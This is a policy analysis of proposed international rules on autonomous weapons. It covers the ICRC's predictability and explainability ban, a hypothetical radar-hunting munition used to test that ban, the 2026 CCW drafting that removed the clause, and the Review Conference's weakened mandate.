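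The US standard may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains in place. The memorandum calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not list predictability or explainability, but its definition of robustness addresses part of the same problem by including performance "outside intended operating conditions".

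### A hypothetical radar hunter

Suppose engineers test a loitering munition designed to attack enemy radars. The numbers here are invented. On the test range, they expose the munition to 1,000 signals from civilian radars, such as those that track weather and air traffic, and it attacks 10 of them. Its measured error rate is 1 percent per civilian radar encountered. Because 1,000 trials are only a sample, the true rate in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 percent.

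Suppose a commander sends the munition out for one hour over 20 square kilometres of terrain much like the range, with its software unchanged. The commander knows of two civilian radars there. The chance that the munition attacks at least one of them is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent. Even with the highest plausible error rate, the chance is under 4 percent.

Suppose another commander sends the same munition out for twelve hours over 2,000 square kilometres of mountains, where nobody has tested it and signals echo off the slopes. This commander guesses that it will encounter 60 civilian radars. If the error rate were still 1 percent, the chance of attacking at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. If the echoes raised the rate to 5 percent, the chance would be about 95 percent. The commander has no evidence for either rate.

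Finally, suppose a new version flies for one hour over the original small area but learns after launch. When it finds an enemy radar, it adds other nearby signals to its target profile. The test result applies to the profile it had at launch. Once that profile changes, nobody can calculate the risk to the two civilian radars, because the munition may have started to treat one of them as a target.

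| Version | Chance of attacking a civilian radar | Under the ICRC's 2021 wording | Under the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed software, tested conditions, one hour | About 2% | Probably permissible | Probably lawful, subject to proportionality and precautions |
| Fixed software, untested mountains, twelve hours | Unknown: 45% and 95% are both possible | Prohibited in this use | Probably an indiscriminate attack |
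| Learning after launch, one hour | Unknown | Prohibited because of its design | Arguable either way |

The first result holds only if "sufficiently" allows for a 2 percent risk. The ICRC's 2026 paper would have commanders ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law, and on a strict reading even this commander could not ensure that. The result also depends on the software. If the munition hit the weather radar and its opaque classifier did not show why, nobody could explain the strike, even though the commander could predict the risk. The ICRC's "and" requires both prediction and explanation, so the ban would then cover the weapon despite its good test record.

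In the mountains, the ICRC's clause and existing law probably lead to the same answer, but for different reasons. If careful trials had established a 45 percent risk of hitting a civilian radar, the commander could predict the danger quite well, and the ICRC's clause would apply less clearly. The attack would be no easier to defend under existing law, since the commander would be knowingly accepting that risk. A weapon can be predictably dangerous, so a ban on unpredictable weapons could not replace the ordinary rules on attacks.

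The proposed ban and existing law could lead to different results for the learning munition. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its functioning can change so that it applies force in ways its user did not foresee. A government that wanted to keep the munition could reply that it stays inside a small area full of enemy radars, that its operators have excluded the two civilian sites, and that it can therefore be aimed at military objectives in its normal use. Existing law does not clearly settle that argument. In its own paper, the ICRC concludes only that machine-learning weapons whose effects a commander cannot reasonably anticipate would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature.

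### Whether the ban would only repeat existing law

Governments that see no need for a ban can cite the ICRC's own reasoning. In a 2021 background paper, the ICRC describes certain autonomous weapons as already unlawful, notably those whose effects, in normal or expected use, "could not be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Its proposed ban uses almost exactly the same words. If the ICRC's reading of the law is right, the ban would mostly restate rules that already bind every state.

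Supporters can reply, with some justification, that writing the requirement down makes the threshold explicit, though "sufficiently" is no more precise than the existing test of whether a weapon can be directed at a specific military objective. But the clause would change what a reviewer has to establish. Under existing law, the reviewer asks what the weapon is capable of, and a state can answer with good test scores. Under the ICRC's clause, not knowing enough about the weapon is itself a reason to prohibit it. The owner of the learning munition would have to show that people can anticipate what it will attack, even if critics could not prove that it would go wrong.

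Another reply is that the ban would cover design as well as use. Existing law already covers both, through separate rules on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, so the ban's wider coverage adds less than it seems to. The practical benefit is probably that the ban would influence projects earlier. A developer who knows that learning in use is banned can leave it out from the start, whereas a general rule about indiscriminate weapons may not affect the project until a lawyer reviews a nearly finished product.

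The requirement of explanation would add the most. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) begins its list of unsettled issues with whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Under the ICRC's clause, it could not. This might rule out an opaque weapon that hits fewer civilians than the transparent one an army would use instead. The US warning about losing "smart" weapons is therefore a stronger objection to this requirement than to the rest of the clause.

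How many weapons an explainability requirement would rule out depends on what counts as an explanation. An investigator might be satisfied with a log showing that the munition detected a certain frequency and pulse pattern, matched them to its profile and dived. Many weapons could record this. If the investigator also has to know why a neural network gave the signal a high score, few weapons that use neural networks would pass.

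A treaty would also be harder to change than national policy. The United States now plans to review its directive every year, and it could relax the requirement for explainable technology in a future version without asking any other government.

### Too broad or too loose

A vague standard could catch weapons that almost nobody wants to ban. A ship's missile defence fires within seconds at objects its crew did not choose, and a navy might add machine learning to help it tell drones from birds. The crew could not explain each classification, but on the open sea, with an operator watching and nothing else in range, they would know quite well what the system could hit. The 2021 wording, which is about effects, would probably allow such a system, but the ICRC's later wording, about "functioning and effects", might prohibit it.

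Directive 3000.09 handles such cases with an exemption. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks can skip the senior reviews if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. They still need testing and a legal review. A treaty could make a similar exception, though governments would then argue about what counts as defence. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse even the existing categories, such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons.

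The same vagueness could let almost anything pass. Each government would decide for itself whether its officers understood a weapon sufficiently, and military secrecy would keep others from checking. The Pentagon's definition of minimising failures shows how much discretion this leaves. It means reducing unintended strikes "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so an army may accept more risk when it has a greater need for a mission to succeed.

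Negotiators are unlikely to agree on an error rate, but they could reduce both dangers by specifying the evidence a state must have. For the radar hunter, they could require a record of the terrain and signals tested, forbid using the munition in other conditions without new tests, and forbid adding targets after launch. The first commander could meet all three requirements. The second would break the rule on untested conditions, and the learning munition would fail because of its design.

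Other governments would still have to trust that the records were honest. Even domestic oversight is limited. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a bill that would make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing. The bill would give American legislators some of the evidence needed to judge whether a weapon behaves as its users expect, but it would give foreign governments no right to see that evidence.

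## What states accepted in the talks up to November 2026

For most of a year, the expert group had a draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can foresee. The draft was narrower than the ICRC's proposal, and most of it was cut in the last days of drafting in September 2026. In November, the CCW's Review Conference agreed to work on an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding or prohibit anything.

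### The clause in the rolling text

Part of the clause is older than the rolling text. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, an earlier list of points that might win consensus included that it is unlawful to use weapons whose effects "cannot be limited" in accordance with humanitarian law. That point did not cover whether the effects can be foreseen.

The group's Dutch chair, In den Bosch, began the rolling text in 2024 with more emphasis on control than it later had. The November 2024 version, described in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, would have banned systems that lacked context-appropriate human control and judgement, which is close to the campaigners' test. In the GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025, a lack of control was no longer a ground for prohibition. Control was "needed" to keep a weapon's use lawful,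 and states "should" ensure it through a list of measures.

The December text banned the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It differed from the ICRC's 2021 wording in three ways.

The wording had changed from "designed or used" to "use", so the rule now covered commanders but not developers. Other paragraphs partly made up for this. States were to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures, and they had to take the prohibitions into account in design and development. But a government could still build a weapon that learns in use as long as it believed there was some lawful way to use it.

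The December wording also changed the ICRC's verbs. It used "anticipated", which means roughly the same as "predicted", but dropped the requirement to explain and added a requirement to limit. This was arguably an improvement, because the ICRC's clause applies awkwardly to a weapon that is predictably dangerous. Under the December wording, the commander must also be able to limit the danger.

The threshold had changed the most. The ICRC asked for effects to be "sufficiently" predictable, which would have been a new, though vague, standard. The December text took its threshold from existing law. This made it easier for governments that oppose new rules to accept, since on its face it added no obligations. It also meant that two states that interpreted the law differently could both sign the clause without changing their practices.

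A separate paragraph covered learning in use, the ICRC's main candidate for a ban, with a recommendation instead of a ban. States should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A radar-hunting munition that added new signals to its target profile by itself would probably fail this test. A version that needed an operator's approval for each addition would pass, even if the operator did not know why the software had proposed it.

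All of this was provisional. The text opened with the understanding that nothing had reached consensus until everything had.

### The last week of drafting

In den Bosch circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026, according to UNODA's document list (2026). Paragraph 32 kept the ban on use. Paragraph 39(c) went further than the December text by requiring the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

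In its August working paper the ICRC asked states to keep both, and argued that together they put into practice the rule against indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also wanted to add a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The July draft contained neither, though earlier versions of the rolling text had included the second. The ICRC nonetheless judged the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027.

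Few of the delegations whose remarks appear in the United Nations transcript objected to the idea itself when they discussed the predictability paragraph on 2 September. Mexico said the paragraph's terms provided foundations for meaningful human control and accountability, and Peru wanted to keep those terms. Ukraine, which was then fighting a war with heavy drone use, said the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user of a weapon wants it to be reliable and predictable.

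The difficulty was again how much predictability and explainability to require. Australia could accept "predictable" and "explainable" with a qualifier such as "adequately", since the aim was for the people using the weapon to know enough to exercise judgement. Singapore agreed, and noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the paragraph set. The United Kingdom pointed out that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It suggested adding "sufficiently" and dropping "traceable", which it thought "explainable" already covered. Engineers call an AI system traceable when they can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind its output.

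Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, or ethical considerations, and that it now covers only humanitarian law rather than international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, writes that the group repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" but never agreed on it. He adds that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term. His abstract is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

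The group's report is dated Friday 4 September. That afternoon, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch suspended the meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and called delegates back for 7.30 pm. They finished in the early hours of Saturday. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

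States accepted a more general version of paragraph 32 than the one the ICRC had asked them to keep. Human Rights Watch found that the text included restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and affirmed that compliance requires human control and judgement. The following week, In den Bosch presented the report and described a further requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". Of the ICRC's three verbs from 2021, states therefore accepted "understood" and left out "predicted" and "explained".

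Another draft paragraph dealt with mission parameters. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it read this paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within parameters a human had authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. That reading allows a good deal of learning if the authorised parameters are wide enough.

The group agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which it had failed to do for years. Paragraph 25 characterises such a system as weapons and technological components operating together that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with resulting loss of life, without intervention by the person operating the system. In den Bosch recorded that a system's capability determines whether it fits this characterisation. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's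 purpose or primary function.

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls the formula a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Under the new wording, a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers could form an autonomous weapon in combinations that change over time and may be impossible to determine in advance. This would complicate any future rule on predictability, because a reviewer can hardly test a weapon without knowing which parts belong to it.

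### Conferences and votes outside the CCW

While the expert group was drafting, supporters of a treaty gathered backing elsewhere. Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments in February 2023, and regional meetings followed in Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Austria held a worldwide conference in Vienna in April 2024. Thirty states endorsed its chair's summary within three months, according to Spoiler Alert's *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*. That is a modest number, but endorsing the summary asked more of a government than voting for further talks, because it set out reasons for a treaty and what should be in it.

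In October 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric jointly called for states to conclude a treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions by the end of 2026. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* recalls this target. When they renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, states could no longer meet the deadline. Guterres and Spoljaric described the November conference as "the clearest path available" for states to decide to negotiate.

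The UN General Assembly, where the majority rules, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The votes in the plenary were:

| Plenary vote | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

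The United States had voted for the first two resolutions. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the plenary, backed that year's resolution with 163 states in favour. Committee and plenary totals often differ because some delegations miss one of the votes, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 2025 plenary total, which was one higher.

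These resolutions are not binding, and the first three did not open treaty negotiations. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report, and the 2024 one led to consultations in New York, where in den Bosch explained his group's work. A state could support all of the resolutions and still prefer a political declaration to a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

States that wanted to negotiate were a minority of the CCW's parties when the drafting began and a majority by its end. In September 2025, 42 states declared the rolling text ready for negotiation. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36 welcomed this but thought it possible, "bordering on likely", that Russia, the United States or others would veto the move to negotiations. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of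 the group's text. After the September session, the count was 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia promptly blocked the agenda. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots was counting states on a slightly different question, whether they supported a binding instrument, and its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the total at 98.

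Supporters disagreed about speed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year, the Guardian reported, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A less demanding proposal, for a binding protocol by 2028, had the backing of a clear majority. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to it:

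- By Thursday evening its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon a new text suggested negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, adding rules "where appropriate". Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
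- Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one containing "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two in the morning the wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference adopted the last version shortly before five on Saturday 21 November. Its central phrase is "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

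Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, and he writes that both gradually weakened the text during the week. But the specific objections he reports from the final night are all Russian. Russia reportedly would not accept "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The US delegation may have had little need to object to words that Russia was already blocking.

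The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported on Friday evening that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. The outcome is slightly different, because the mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. A later meeting could turn it into a protocol if no party objects, but could also adopt guidelines or nothing at all.

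News organisations described the decision in opposite ways. The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, while *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP news agency report in The New Indian Express, led with an agreement to open a path towards regulation. The second account is partly right, because the expert group's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" and states are now supposed to produce the instrument. But the majority got almost none of the substance it had asked for that week, and no commitment that the instrument would prohibit anything. Supporters of the ICRC's first recommendation have to start again from a September text without the clause, under a mandate that does not mention bans.

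Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk while armies are already using the technology. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the outcome raised doubts about whether the whole negotiating framework was viable.

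### Whether to negotiate elsewhere

Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Russia had told the September meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive". The British delegation wanted progress more than Russia did, but it also considered the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work.

The argument for staying in the CCW is that the countries most likely to build these weapons take part in its talks. Even the thin September report commits Russia and the United States to the view that someone must be able to understand what an autonomous weapon will do, and a treaty made without them would not bind them. The argument for leaving is the CCW's record. Its last new protocol dates from 2003 and concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war. It last banned a kind of weapon outright in 1995, when it prohibited blinding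 lasers.

Both sides cite the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In 1996 CCW members could agree only to tighten the convention's restrictions on mines, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined either treaty.

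Supporters of a separate treaty point out that most countries stopped making and trading anti-personnel mines, including some that never joined the mine treaty. Sceptics point to the war in Ukraine, where Russia has laid mines on a huge scale and the United States supplied cluster munitions. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Since then, Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland have left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. The stigma against these weapons seems to hold fairly well in peacetime but less well among countries that feel threatened, which are also the ones now buying drones.

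A ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to enforce than the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Investigators can photograph a mine or a bomblet and identify it, but they can seldom tell from wreckage whether a munition's software was rewriting its target profile. Outsiders would therefore struggle to detect a violation and shame the government responsible. A ban on weapons that target people would have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the victims are visible.

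A treaty written outside these talks could restore what Russia and the United States removed. Its drafters could use paragraphs 32 and 39(c) of the July draft, or the ICRC's original "designed or used", and no single government could strike them out. The rules would bind the armies of member states and probably influence manufacturers who want to sell to them. It is uncertain how many states would join. The 163 votes in the First Committee are a poor guide, and even some of the 98 supporters of a binding instrument might not want one without their larger allies.

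The General Assembly offers a middle route. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the same text by majority vote a few days later. SIPRI (2025) wrote that states would have to decide at the end of 2026 what to do about the existing talks, and that they might be missing a chance to connect them with wider discussions of military AI. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* objects to framing the choice as a binding treaty or nothing.

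States can also negotiate in two forums at once. Talks on cluster munitions continued in the CCW for three years after a separate treaty banning them was finished, and the United States, Russia and China supported a weaker protocol there. In 2011 about fifty governments, most of them already committed to the full ban, rejected the protocol, which blocked it because the CCW decides by consensus.
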